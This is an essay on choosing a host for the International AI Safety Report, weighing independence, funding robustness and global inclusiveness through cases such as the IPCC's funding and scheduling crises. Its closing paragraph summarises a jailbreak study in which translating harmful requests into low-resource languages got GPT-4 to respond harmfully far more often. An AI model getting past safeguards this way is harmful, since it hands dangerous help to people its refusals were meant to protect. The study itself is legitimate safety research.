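At least one government nominee has recorded an objection. Pouget and colleagues recount that the Irish representative published a brief dissent to the interim report of May 2024, expressing concern that its general tone was "excessively negative". Under the AI report's rules, the writers kept their text and readers could see the dissent, whereas IPCC rules would have let Ireland hold up the summary until its tone changed.

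The system worked as intended, but this was an easy test. Ireland wasn't hosting or paying for the report, and it objected to the tone rather than to a particular finding. A finding that embarrassed the British government would be a much harder test, and no dispute over such a finding has become public.

The formal protection also has gaps. The 2024 rules on who controls the text applied only to the two versions of the first report and called for a review before any later one. They provide for an open process "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues", an exception that a government host could interpret broadly. A new hosting agreement should at least limit this exception to specific facts that the host has to keep secret, so that nobody can use it to withhold a whole conclusion.

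Giving the chair so much power creates a different risk, that the report will be captured by the chair's own perspective. Pouget and colleagues define independence as freedom from capture by any "group or perspective". Bengio, the chair, is one of the best-known scientists warning about AI's dangers, and he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI. The contributors include people who disagree with him, such as Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser to the second edition, and Sayash Kapoor, one of its writers, who are both well-known critics of exaggerated claims about AI. Their presence helps, but Bengio has the final say.

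The UN's committee on atomic radiation falls between these two. Governments supply data and review drafts but don't approve them, and the General Assembly then passes resolutions acknowledging the reports. A host could seek a similar acknowledgement for the AI report, which would give governments some connection to the findings without letting them edit the text. Pouget and colleagues doubt that this model would suit a UN process on AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic benefits and safety standards. Governments might also refuse to acknowledge a report that criticised them.

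### Company money

The best evidence on company influence comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane systematic review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, covered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies found favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often as the others, and reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often.

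Poor methods don't seem to explain the gap. The two groups did about equally well on most standard checks, and sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Companies may instead choose weak comparison drugs, or publish their successes more readily than their failures. They may also sponsor products that are more likely to work, in which case some of the difference is not due to bias. The conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often, so reviewers should read the results for themselves.

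The problem is probably at least as serious in AI, because developers often run the tests, own the product and decide which results to publish. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of sponsorship on AI research on a similar scale. A report that summarises company studies accurately could still inherit their bias, and checking each study's methods wouldn't be enough to remove it.

### The glyphosate dispute

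Even a body that avoids close ties to companies can face a long dispute over independence. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard.

The two bodies had used different evidence. IARC relied on publicly available studies, and considered commercial weedkillers as well as pure glyphosate. The European authority concentrated on the pure substance and also used unpublished studies from manufacturers. Excluding unpublished studies may leave out relevant data, but including them means relying on research that outsiders may be unable to check.

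Each side then accused the other of bias. Critics of IARC pointed to an adviser at its meeting who soon afterwards began working for law firms that were suing Monsanto, the main manufacturer. He had attended as an "invited specialist", a role for experts with a possible conflict of interest, who can answer questions but don't take part in the classification. Critics of the manufacturers pointed to internal Monsanto emails, which became public in court cases and suggested that its staff had helped write supposedly independent papers. In late 2025 a journal retracted one of these papers, an influential review from 2000.

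IARC's conflict-of-interest rules didn't prevent the dispute, but they allowed IARC to answer critics who asked whether the adviser had voted. The host of the AI report should expect similar accusations as soon as a finding threatens a company's income, and will need records showing who wrote each passage and what evidence they used.

### AI researchers' ties to industry

A strict ban on industry ties would exclude a large part of the field. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined computer science professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. These universities aren't typical of the world, but a report's chair would look for writers at places like them.

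Academic conferences have similar ties. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, should organise scientific agreement on AI policy. Bommasani, who also helped to write the second edition of the AI report, acknowledges that NeurIPS depends extensively on industry funding and that industry's role extends to its leadership, but thinks the conference could manage this much as it manages conflicts in peer review. That seems optimistic, because a conference can replace a conflicted reviewer but has no obvious remedy when the whole organisation depends on industry funding.

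None of the 33 people listed as writers of the AI report's second edition gives an AI developer as their employer. By contrast, 6% of authors on the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions worked in the private sector, some of them at Saudi Aramco and Chevron. But the AI report's contributor list shows only affiliations, not grants, shares, consulting work or former employers, so a reader can't tell how many of the writers have a financial link to a company they assess.

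### Safeguards and how well they work

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt. A host could publish each contributor's funding, shareholdings and paid work for the past few years, and update the list for every edition. But readers may not know how to use this information. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't correct for it enough. A scientific report has more expert readers than a laboratory game, but the host still shouldn't rely on disclosure alone.

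Recusal goes further, because it takes the decision away from the person with the conflict. A researcher with a grant from Google DeepMind, for example, might write about AI and jobs but leave the assessment of that company's safeguards to someone else. IARC applies the same principle to its invited specialists. But only a few people understand some of these subjects, and most of them may have ties to the same companies. In that case the host could let them explain the evidence and have others draw the conclusions.

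Mixed funding is harder to judge. Pouget and colleagues suggest that the International Science Council could combine money from governments and philanthropies so that it depends less on any one funder. This should help if the funders want different things, but much less if they all rely on the same industry, for instance if a philanthropy's wealth comes from shares in AI companies. There is little direct evidence on what mix of funders a scientific report needs.

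Publishing review comments has a clearer benefit, since Crippa and Bayer could find the home-country pattern only because the IPCC releases governments' comments. It's less clear that publication prevents favouritism, because the IPCC already published comments when the authors they studied made their decisions. Naming the person who accepted each comment might make favouritism more embarrassing, but it might also let academics show their loyalty to governments. A host should therefore probably publish the reasons for each decision without naming who made it.

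The IPCC's reforms are the best-known attempt to fix several of these problems together. In 2009 someone published emails taken from climate scientists, and critics treated them as proof of misconduct. Around the same time, it emerged that the IPCC's 2007 assessment had wrongly predicted that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* describes how these events led the IPCC to change its procedures.

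In 2010 the UN secretary-general and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, for an independent review. The council judged the assessment process successful overall, but found that the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders and authors. It recommended adopting one, limiting the chair to a single assessment, and asking governments for written comments before the approval meeting. It also recommended a stronger role for review editors, who check that authors respond properly to comments. Reviewers had questioned the glacier claim before publication, but the authors hadn't dealt with their doubts. The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011.

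The effect of the reforms is hard to judge because nobody measured bias in the same way before and after them. Crippa and Bayer found the home-country pattern in a report published eleven years after the new policy. Rules aimed mainly at financial interests might not cover an academic who favours the government that funds research at home. The AI report's host could address this with fairly little effort by having a writer who works in another country check each response to a government's comments.

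## Robustness against political and commercial disputes

In October 2011 the members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, voted to admit Palestine. American laws from the early 1990s barred the government from funding any UN agency that admitted it. The United States, which had supplied 22% of UNESCO's regular budget, stopped paying. UNESCO kept its new member but had to freeze hiring and cut programmes that had nothing to do with the dispute.

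UNESCO's largest funder stopped paying because UNESCO had acted independently of it. A smaller host that drew most of its income from one government might have had to close. A candidate's record on independence is therefore weak evidence of its robustness, and a government has to check the two separately.

### How a dispute reaches a report

Political disputes affect a host most visibly when a member leaves. In *Hello, Goodbye*, Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas (2019) identified about 200 withdrawals from 493 intergovernmental organisations between 1945 and 2014, which is few given the number of memberships. Rising nationalism at home was a poor predictor of withdrawal. Governments were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members and when other countries had already left. A host should therefore plan for the possibility that one departure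 leads to another.

A member can also stay in an organisation but stop paying. Compulsory dues may give only limited protection against this, even if they sound safer than voluntary gifts. UNESCO's dues were compulsory, but when the United States stopped paying, the main penalty was the loss of its vote two years later. Late payment also causes trouble, because a secretariat can't sign contracts using money it hasn't yet received. Around the UN climate talks in Bonn in mid-2026, the IPCC told delegates that it had received only 19% of its approved budget for the year, according to the Pacific news agency PINA (2026).

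If decisions need everyone's agreement, a member can stop the work by objecting to the budget or the timetable, without leaving or withholding anything. The OECD generally works by consensus among its 38 members, and Pouget and colleagues counted this against its robustness. Line-by-line approval gives governments a similar power over the text, but even at a host without that procedure, one member may still be able to block the budget.

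A government may instead keep the host but change its remit, as Britain and the United States did in 2025 when they renamed their AI safety institutes and shifted their priorities. This can harm the report even if nobody interferes with it directly, because the staff who know the subject may be moved to other work.

Travel bans and sanctions affect individual contributors. Dawn's *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing* reported that American envoys stayed away from the IPCC's session in Hangzhou in early 2025. Katherine Calvin, then NASA's chief scientist and co-chair of the IPCC's group on cutting emissions, also stayed away. NASA ended the contract for the staff who supported that group. A similar decision by a host government could remove a report's chair and part of its secretariat in one week.

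Sanctions can interfere with reviewing too. In May 2019, after the US government restricted exports to the Chinese company Huawei, the engineering society IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It lifted the ban within days, after the US Commerce Department clarified the rules. A journal can absorb a few days' confusion, but an AI report with a two-week review round and very few reviewers from Chinese companies could lose all of them. A host that operates under US law, or depends on American banks or software, should probably get legal advice on this before it invites anyone.

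Companies can cut off access as well. Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026 because of a government order, but a company could also cut off access because it disliked a finding or was in a lawsuit with one of the host's funders. Commercial disputes can also threaten a host's government funding. After the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen, Republican members of the US Congress questioned whether the government should keep funding the agency.

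### The IPCC loses its largest funder

The IPCC is the closest available case of a scientific assessment caught in political and commercial disputes. Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme, set it up in 1988. Its secretariat is at the WMO's headquarters in Geneva, and its authors are volunteers. A trust fund, made up of voluntary contributions from countries and organisations, pays for most other costs. The largest share of the money helps representatives of developing countries and of countries moving to a market economy attend meetings.

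This arrangement had come under strain once before, when the United States made no contribution in the 2017 fiscal year. The IPCC had to draw on its reserves, according to Common Dreams (2017). The Netherlands announced that it would double its payment and urged others to give more. The two vice-chairs who led an IPCC finance group warned that reports already under way would be at risk unless the panel settled its funding soon (IPCC, 2018). The reports still appeared between 2021 and 2023, and under President Biden the United States gave an average of $1.7 million a year.

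The second test has been harder. The United States paid the IPCC nothing in the first half of 2025, according to the Turkish newspaper Ekonomim's *İklim krizinin bilimsel hafızasını tutan IPCC, finansman kriziyle karşı karşıya*. On 7 January 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering government agencies to withdraw from 66 organisations "as soon as possible". The memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists both the IPCC and IPBES, the biodiversity panel. The 66 equal about a third of the total number of withdrawals that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found over seven decades, although some are UN offices that have no membership to leave.

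The memorandum lists the IPCC and IPBES under "Non-United Nations Organizations" but omits the IPCC's two parent bodies and the OECD. So the United States left the panel without leaving the organisation that houses it. Having a large and stable parent kept the IPCC's office open but did not protect its income. The United States could still leave the omitted bodies, since Trump states in the memorandum that he is still reviewing further findings from the Secretary of State. The US government has also opposed the UN's new AI panel, so it would be unwise to assume that AI assessments are exempt.

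American scientists have mostly continued to take part. A group of universities working with the American Geophysical Union had already nominated experts when the government didn't. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* reports that about 50 authors and reviewers from the United States were still participating in spring 2026. This arrangement is worth copying, because a report whose contributors don't need their government's nomination can keep them if that government leaves.

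### What the missing money does

The fund's accounts show that this kind of damage builds up slowly. In 2025 the IPCC spent 6.9 million Swiss francs and received 3.8 million, according to a fundraising paper its secretariat prepared for members (IPCC, 2026). The fund's cash fell from 17.8 million to 14.7 million francs. The usual American payment, worth roughly 1.5 million francs, would have covered about half of the deficit. Contributions from other countries were also uneven, and the fund had already spent more than it received in 2024.

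The secretariat then worked out what would happen if contributions stayed at 3.8 million francs a year through 2029. It set aside 5 million francs for an orderly closure.

| Spending plan | Cost, 2026–2029 | Cash left if income stays flat | Main cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| As budgeted, less usual savings | 32.9 million francs | None by the end of 2028 | None |
| Significant cuts | 26.2 million francs | 3.7 million at the end of 2029 | Many meetings move online; only summaries and glossaries appear in other languages |
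| Severe cuts | 17.4 million francs | 12.5 million at the end of 2029 | All meetings move online; no translation, printing or scientific editing |

Under the first plan, the fund's balance falls below the closing-down reserve in the second half of 2027. Under the last, it starts to grow again. So the IPCC can probably survive if its members accept a much worse process. Many delegates would have to join week-long negotiations by video, some in the middle of the night, and nobody would translate the finished reports. Richard Klein, a scientist who has worked with the IPCC since 1994, told Climate Home News that he expected fewer experts from developing countries to take part, according to Ekonomim.

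Pouget and colleagues ask for a host that can operate "without distortion". If a report loses some of its contributors because their travel is not funded, it will contain different expertise. This counts as distortion even though nobody has altered a finding, and a government that looks only at whether the host is still publishing would miss it.

The sums are small for governments. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, told Inside Climate News in the spring that "this is not big money" and that he had no "existential angst" about it for the moment. Mike Hulme, a Cambridge geographer who studies the panel, thought that five or six countries could cover the missing American funding with less than half a million dollars each. He was more worried that the shared assumptions behind the IPCC were weakening, and events later in the year suggest that he was right.

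### Six meetings without a timetable

The IPCC's members have also failed to agree on when to publish the three main parts of its next assessment. One group wants all three published in time for a review of climate action that concludes in November 2028. Another, in which Saudi Arabia, India and Russia are prominent, wants the parts on adapting to climate change and on cutting emissions published in 2029. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) counted six failures in a row by the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa.

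The case for more time has some merit. Joyce Kimutai, a climate scientist who represents Kenya, argues that a very fast process "wouldn't be inclusive", as quoted in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026). Scientists in poorer countries may struggle to publish in time or to get leave for unpaid work. The panel selected its authors only in August 2025, so the early schedule gives them less than three years. But the chair of the Least Developed Countries group called delay "a betrayal to vulnerable developing countries", according to Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time* (2026). Others say they want more time for the sake of many of these same countries.

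Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four scheduling options that remained in Addis Ababa. The earliest and latest options differ by nine months for the report on adaptation and ten months for the one on emissions. A ten-month delay is modest for a climate assessment with a cycle of five to seven years, but an annual AI report delayed that long would lose almost an entire edition.

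The dispute then spread to the budget. India, Iraq, Syria, Burkina Faso and Tunisia opposed discussing it before the work plan was settled, according to Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse*. This made some sense, since the cost depends partly on the dates. But a disagreement about ten months could then have left the IPCC with no budget for 2027. Skea suspended the session with neither the work plan nor the budget settled.

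Governments met again online in early December. Countries that opposed the early dates first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the panel's work. They gave way when a coalition from five continents resisted and China joined the majority, according to a French diplomatic source cited in La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos*. The members approved about 10 million francs for 2027 and postponed the decision on the timetable to a March session in Singapore.

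Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, told *Le Figaro* that the IPCC's upbeat press release was "misleading" and that the work could continue, "but under very difficult conditions" (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026). Climate Home News reported that funding for some of the meetings needed to prepare the main reports has also slipped to March (cited in UA.News, *Grupa klimatyczna ONZ odroczyła finansowanie kluczowych spotkań*).

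An approved budget also only allows the IPCC to spend money and doesn't supply it. By October, Skea put annual contributions at 3.5 million francs. If contributions stay at that level, and the IPCC spends the 8.8 million its secretariat projected for 2026 and the full 10 million in 2027, it will have about 2.9 million left at the end of 2027. It wants 5 million for an orderly closure. It may well spend less than it budgets, as it usually has, but the December agreement didn't solve the funding problem.

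The United States did a lot of financial damage by leaving, but countries that stayed caused more of the delay. For the AI report, the voting rule therefore matters at least as much as the list of members. A host could, for example, automatically renew last year's budget whenever members fail to agree on a new one, so that a single objector could block an increase but not stop the work.

### Which organisations survive

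*Death of International Organizations* (Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) traced 561 intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 and found that more than a third had ceased to exist. Her follow-up, *What Kills International Organisations?* (2021), found that outside shocks, such as wars and economic crises, were a leading immediate cause. Such shocks were more likely to end organisations that were new, had few members or lacked a central structure.

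In *Institutional Design for a Post-Liberal Order* (2021), Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra tested whether an organisation's design helps it survive longer. Secretariat size stood out, as organisations with more staff were more likely to survive. A larger staff can look for new funders, find allies among friendly governments and propose changes before a crisis becomes fatal. In a separate study of how 75 organisations responded to COVID-19, they found that those with more administrative capacity were better able to use the crisis to expand their work.

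Governments give large staffs to organisations that they value and would probably keep alive anyway, which must explain some of the apparent benefit of a big secretariat. Hiring another 50 people at the host would therefore not necessarily make the AI report safer, and the bigger payroll would use up reserves faster.

Survival is a low standard, because an organisation can survive without achieving much. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Julia Gray (2018) classed about half of the international economic organisations she studied as alive and about 38% as "zombies", which still existed but made little progress towards their goals. The livelier organisations tended to have secretariats that had more freedom to act and were better placed to attract good staff. A zombie host might be worse for the AI report than one that had closed, because governments would have less reason to replace it.

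In their 2024 ratings of candidate hosts, Pouget and colleagues rated the network of AI safety institutes "Strong" on robustness, partly because its small membership and technical focus made dramatic disagreements less likely. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's survival data, however, suggest that small and new organisations are more fragile. Both can be true, since ten like-minded governments may quarrel less often than a hundred, but each one that leaves takes away a larger share of the money and staff. I'd give more weight to the survival data, because the network barely existed when it was rated.

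### Measuring dependence on a few funders

Economists measure how far a few companies dominate a market by squaring each company's share and adding the squares. The same calculation can measure how far a few funders dominate a host's funding. With five equal funders, each share is 0.2, its square is 0.04, and the total is 0.20. If one funder pays 60% and four others pay 10% each, the total is 0.36 + (4 × 0.01) = 0.40. With a single funder, the total is 1, the maximum.

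The purpose of squaring is to make large shares count for more. Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares gives a rough number of "effective" funders. The second host has five donors, but its funding is about as concentrated as if it had two and a half equal funders.

The accounts of the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC), which was also on the American withdrawal list, show why this is better than counting donors. The UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026) lists about $37 million in gifts to the fund from 19 donors in the first eight months of 2026. The sum of squared shares is about 0.18, equivalent to between five and six equal donors. Bloomberg Philanthropies alone gave a third of the money, and four private foundations together gave half. The fund has evidently found money outside governments, but losing one foundation's support would now hurt it badly.

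The measure treats every funder as a separate decision-maker, but allies may leave together. If two of the five equal funders always act as one, their joint share is 0.4 and the total rises from 0.20 to 0.28. A careful government would calculate it both ways. The measure also leaves out help in kind, which can disappear without any change in the donor table. Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States have supported the IPCC's data centre in kind, according to an IPCC budget paper (2025).

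The answer for the AI report is probably close to 1 at present. The UK has provided the operational support, and no public budget shows how much Mila or anyone else contributes. The report has been lucky so far that Britain has kept paying through a change of government and the abolition of the department in charge.

### How long a reserve lasts

Funding concentration shows only how large a shock could be. To estimate how long a host could cope, a government can divide the host's reserve by the monthly shortfall it would face if its largest funder left.

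Suppose a hypothetical host has a budget of 5 million a year, in any currency, and gets 60% of it from one funder, as in the example above. If that funder leaves, the host loses 3 million a year, or 0.25 million a month. A reserve of 1.5 million would cover the loss for six months, which is half of a yearly cycle.

| Change to the illustration | Monthly gap | How long the reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|
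| None | 0.25 million | 6 months |
| Host cuts spending by 1 million a year | About 0.17 million | 9 months |
| Host must keep 0.5 million for closing costs | 0.25 million | 4 months |
| Five equal funders, and one leaves | About 0.08 million | 18 months |

For this host, spreading the funding across more funders gives more protection than cutting the budget by a fifth. The table assumes that the other funders keep paying and that the departing one gives no notice. A year's notice would be worth 3 million to the host, twice its reserve, so governments should ask for multi-year pledges with a notice period. A government may still break its pledge, as happened to UNESCO.

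The IPCC entered 2026 with enough cash for about 20 months at that year's projected rate of spending, which is the main reason it still had time to argue. The invented host has enough for less than four months. A six-month reserve may still be enough if the funder leaves in the seventh month of the cycle, because the writers have a full draft by then and the reserve can carry them to publication. If the funder leaves in the second month, the money runs out in the eighth, probably in the middle of the review.

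## Global inclusiveness: which countries take part, and how

Kenya's government nominates a member of the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel. A Nairobi think tank and a Nairobi technology company reviewed drafts of the second edition, and a national newspaper covered its release at a Kenyan university (The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*). But none of the report's 33 writers lists a Kenyan institution, and Kenya has no say over who runs the secretariat.

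Pouget and colleagues use global inclusiveness as a criterion but don't separate these roles. Separating them helps because a host can do well on one and badly on another.

| Role | What it lets a country do | Present arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the host | Vote on money, rules and leadership | The UK alone, with help from Mila in Canada |
| Nominator of advisers | Choose someone to comment on drafts | 29 countries |
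| Home of authors | Have its researchers weigh the evidence | Almost entirely Europe and North America |
| Reviewer | Have its companies and civil society groups correct drafts | About 48 organisations, at least five of them African |
| Source of evidence | Supply studies, incident records and figures on use | No public breakdown by country |
| Reader | Use the findings in a familiar language | First edition's summary in six languages |

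The roles near the top of the table carry more power and are harder to share. A host could look inclusive with little effort by adding nominators and translations while the same few countries kept writing the text.

### Who took part in each edition

The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page describes the panel as nominees of the 30 nations the government had invited to the Bletchley Park summit, plus the UN, the EU and the OECD. The interim report and the first full report named the same 30 countries, and the second edition named 29. No country has joined since the report began, and only the United States has left.

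The change is easy to miss because the second edition says that "over 30 countries and international organisations" nominated advisers (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The total is 32, and it exceeds 30 only because it includes the three organisations. The chair's website puts the number at 29 nations.

Nine of the 29 countries on the panel are European. Three of Africa's 54 countries take part (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda), as do three from Latin America (Brazil, Chile and Mexico). The panel is broader by population than by number of countries. Its members contain more than half of the world's people, mostly because they include China and India.

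The writers work in far fewer places. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 lists 30, including its two leaders. Two of the 30 worked at institutions in mainland China or Hong Kong. The second edition lists 33, one of whom works at a Chinese organisation, Concordia AI in Beijing. Neither edition lists a writer at an African, Latin American or Indian institution. These figures count people by where they work, so a Nigerian researcher at a Washington think tank counts as American. That researcher may still know a lot about Nigeria, but probably has less contact with its ministries and universities than someone in Lagos.

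The range of reviewers has become somewhat broader. At least five African organisations reviewed the second edition, up from two for the first, and two Indian organisations also reviewed it. The secretariat can evidently find reviewers outside the richest countries, and some of these reviewers could presumably help write the report too.

Language is a smaller problem. The first edition's summary appeared in six languages, but not in the main languages of Brazil, Indonesia or Japan, which all nominate advisers. An official in Jakarta can read the English text, but a local journalist or member of parliament may not be able to.

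### The United States and China

Pouget and colleagues' minimum for this criterion is that the countries "most involved" in advanced AI take part, but they don't name those countries. Counting involvement in "deploying" AI could add India, because it has many users, or small rich countries where a large share of the population uses AI. Any sensible list would still begin with the United States and China, and Pouget and colleagues call China's inclusion "a crucial component of the report's success".

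The two countries take part in the second edition in almost opposite ways.

| Role in the second edition | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Government nominee | No | Yes |
| Writers | Nine at American universities | One, at Concordia AI |
| Senior advisers | Seven at American universities | Two, both at Tsinghua University |
| Company reviewers | Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others | None |

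China's government has nominated an adviser for every version of the report. The American nominee for the first two versions, Saif Khan, worked at the Department of Commerce. The first full report was finished before President Trump returned to office, so the American support for it came from the Biden administration. The UK government's November 2025 update still counted 30 countries on the panel, but the second edition came out without the United States. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but had declined to back the final version.

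The Department of Commerce gave no public reason. The United States had also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January, so the decision may have had little to do with the report's contents. To back an edition, a country only has to let its name appear among the nominators, and both full editions carry a notice that they don't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported them.

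If the criterion requires governments to take part, the second edition fails the minimum, because one of the two leading governments stayed out. If participation by researchers and companies is enough, the United States is the best-represented country and China only just qualifies. The first reading is closer to the criterion's wording, the "participation and support" of countries, but it would let either government disqualify every possible host by staying away.

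A more workable version would test things that a host can control. Both countries should be able to take part on equal terms, experts from both should be contributing, and a government that has left should be able to return without a new negotiation. The present arrangement probably meets the conditions for access and return, and barely meets the one for Chinese expertise.

Even this version is hard for a new host to meet, because bodies that suit the American or Chinese government tend to put off the other. The OECD and the institutes' network grew out of groups of American allies, and China belongs to neither. China is active on AI at the UN, where the American government has opposed the new scientific panel. Individual scientists can join such bodies more easily than their governments can. The UN Panel has two members each from the United States and China, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General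 Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

Many observers think no global approach to AI safety can work without both the United States and China (ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026)). AI100, a long-running study of AI's effects on society, concluded in November 2026 that rules on AI risk depend on the two countries cooperating, and criticised both for treating AI as a contest they have to win (according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса*). A scientific report requires much less of them than rules would. Neither country has to give up anything to let its scientists describe the evidence, which may be why so many American researchers stayed on after their government left.

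The two governments also began a dialogue on AI in September 2026, around Xi Jinping's visit to the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #82*). This could help a host, because officials who already meet about AI may find it easier to approve a nominee, but it could also hurt if both governments come to prefer a private channel to a public report shared with everyone else.

### Countries outside the main AI initiatives

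The usual figure for exclusion from AI governance is that 118 of the UN's 193 member states, most of them in the global South, had joined none of seven prominent initiatives outside the UN. It comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the September 2024 final report of the UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI. The report covers initiatives including the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration. Seven countries had joined all seven.

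The figure of 118 partly reflects the choice of initiatives. One of the seven was a statement by the G7, so only the G7's members could have joined all seven. Several others came from groups with limited membership. A government can also sign a declaration without sending any scientists, so the count is weak evidence about who helps to produce knowledge. For the International AI Safety Report, the equivalent figure is 164 countries without a nominee.

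Nobody seems to have repeated the count by the same method, and some recent events would raise it while others would lower it. About sixty governments and organisations, including China and India, signed the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and the UK refused. In August 2025, the UN set up its scientific panel by a resolution of all 193 members (Finlay, 2026, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*). If formal membership is the test, the UN's work now leaves no country out. It would be more useful to count how many countries have a researcher who has written or reviewed part of an AI assessment.

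### What the IPCC's authors show

The IPCC has had almost forty years to broaden its authorship, and progress has been slow. *Who Participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and Why* (Claudia Ho-Lem, Hisham Zerriffi and Milind Kandlikar, 2011) found that close to half of all countries had not supplied a single author for the first four assessments. Countries tended to have more authors if they were richer, more populous or English-speaking, or if more of their people had been to university.

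The share has risen since then. According to the IPCC, developing countries and countries in economic transition supplied 37% of the authors it chose for the fifth assessment, 44% for the sixth and about half for the seventh. That is still well below their share of the world's population. The category is very broad, so more authors from China or Brazil would raise the figure even if the number from Chad or Laos did not increase.

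Including authors from more countries may widen the range of views in a report less than people had assumed, according to Esteve Corbera, Laura Calvet-Mir and colleagues (2016). In *Patterns of Authorship in the IPCC Working Group III Report*, they traced where the people who wrote the IPCC's 2014 report on cutting emissions had studied and whom they had published with. American and British institutions had trained a large share of them, including many from other countries.

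An AI report would probably have the same problem, since many leading researchers from China, India and Africa trained at the same few universities. A host should therefore look at what its authors know as well as where they live. Someone who has worked with a bank in Lagos on AI-assisted fraud adds more to the range of evidence than another researcher trained at a leading American laboratory who lives in Singapore.

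### Does taking part make governments accept the findings?

Pouget and colleagues describe involving policymakers in drafting as "a powerful tool for building engagement and acceptance". They do not test this claim, and the evidence elsewhere is mostly case studies.

A dispute in climate research shows what can happen when affected countries don't take part in a report. In 1990 the World Resources Institute, a Washington think tank, published a ranking that put India, China and Brazil among the five largest contributors to global warming. The next year, two Indian environmentalists, Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, objected in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* that the institute had treated methane from subsistence rice farming like carbon dioxide from private cars, and had divided up the Earth's natural capacity to absorb these gases in a way that favoured large emitters. When they reworked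 the institute's figures by population, India's contribution became much smaller. Indian co-authors could have raised these objections before publication, when the institute could still have changed its method or at least explained it.

In *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), Ronald Mitchell, William Clark and colleagues compared a larger set of cases. They found that assessments had more influence when their audiences considered them relevant, credible and legitimate, and that participation could help with each. But the number of cases was still limited, and they differed in many ways. Governments that already care about a problem are also more likely to send experts, so participation and acceptance could go together even if neither caused the other.

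Governments that can take part in a report do not always support it afterwards. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, sentence by sentence. Two months later, at the UN climate talks in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and wanted it only to "note" it, although all four had had every opportunity to take part. Similarly, the American government had a nominee for two versions of the AI report and commented on the third, but still declined to back it.

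Overall, the evidence is fairly weak. Leaving a country out probably gives its government a good excuse to reject the findings. Including it removes that excuse but does much less to overcome a conflict of interest.

A new host could test, with little extra work, whether joining the advisory panel leads a country's officials to cite the report more often. If it planned to add twenty countries, ten this year and ten next year, it could draw lots to decide which go first, then compare how often officials in the two groups cite the report during the first year. With twenty countries, only a large difference would be detectable, but this would still be a better test than any the field has now.

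### The case against including everyone

Some people would keep the number of participating countries small. They might argue that the answer to whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is the same whoever asks, and that a country without advanced AI developers has few people who can judge the evidence. Its nominee would still need time to read each draft, and every additional government makes it harder to finish on schedule. The UN's committee on atomic radiation has only 31 member countries, although radiation can affect people anywhere.

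Including more governments also brings in more of their disputes with each other. When the UN General Assembly appointed its AI panel, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

The usual reply is that these countries have evidence nobody else has. For example, safeguards can fail in languages that developers rarely test. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. By trying several of these languages, they got GPT-4 to respond harmfully to 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% in English. GPT-4 is now old, and current figures may be very different.

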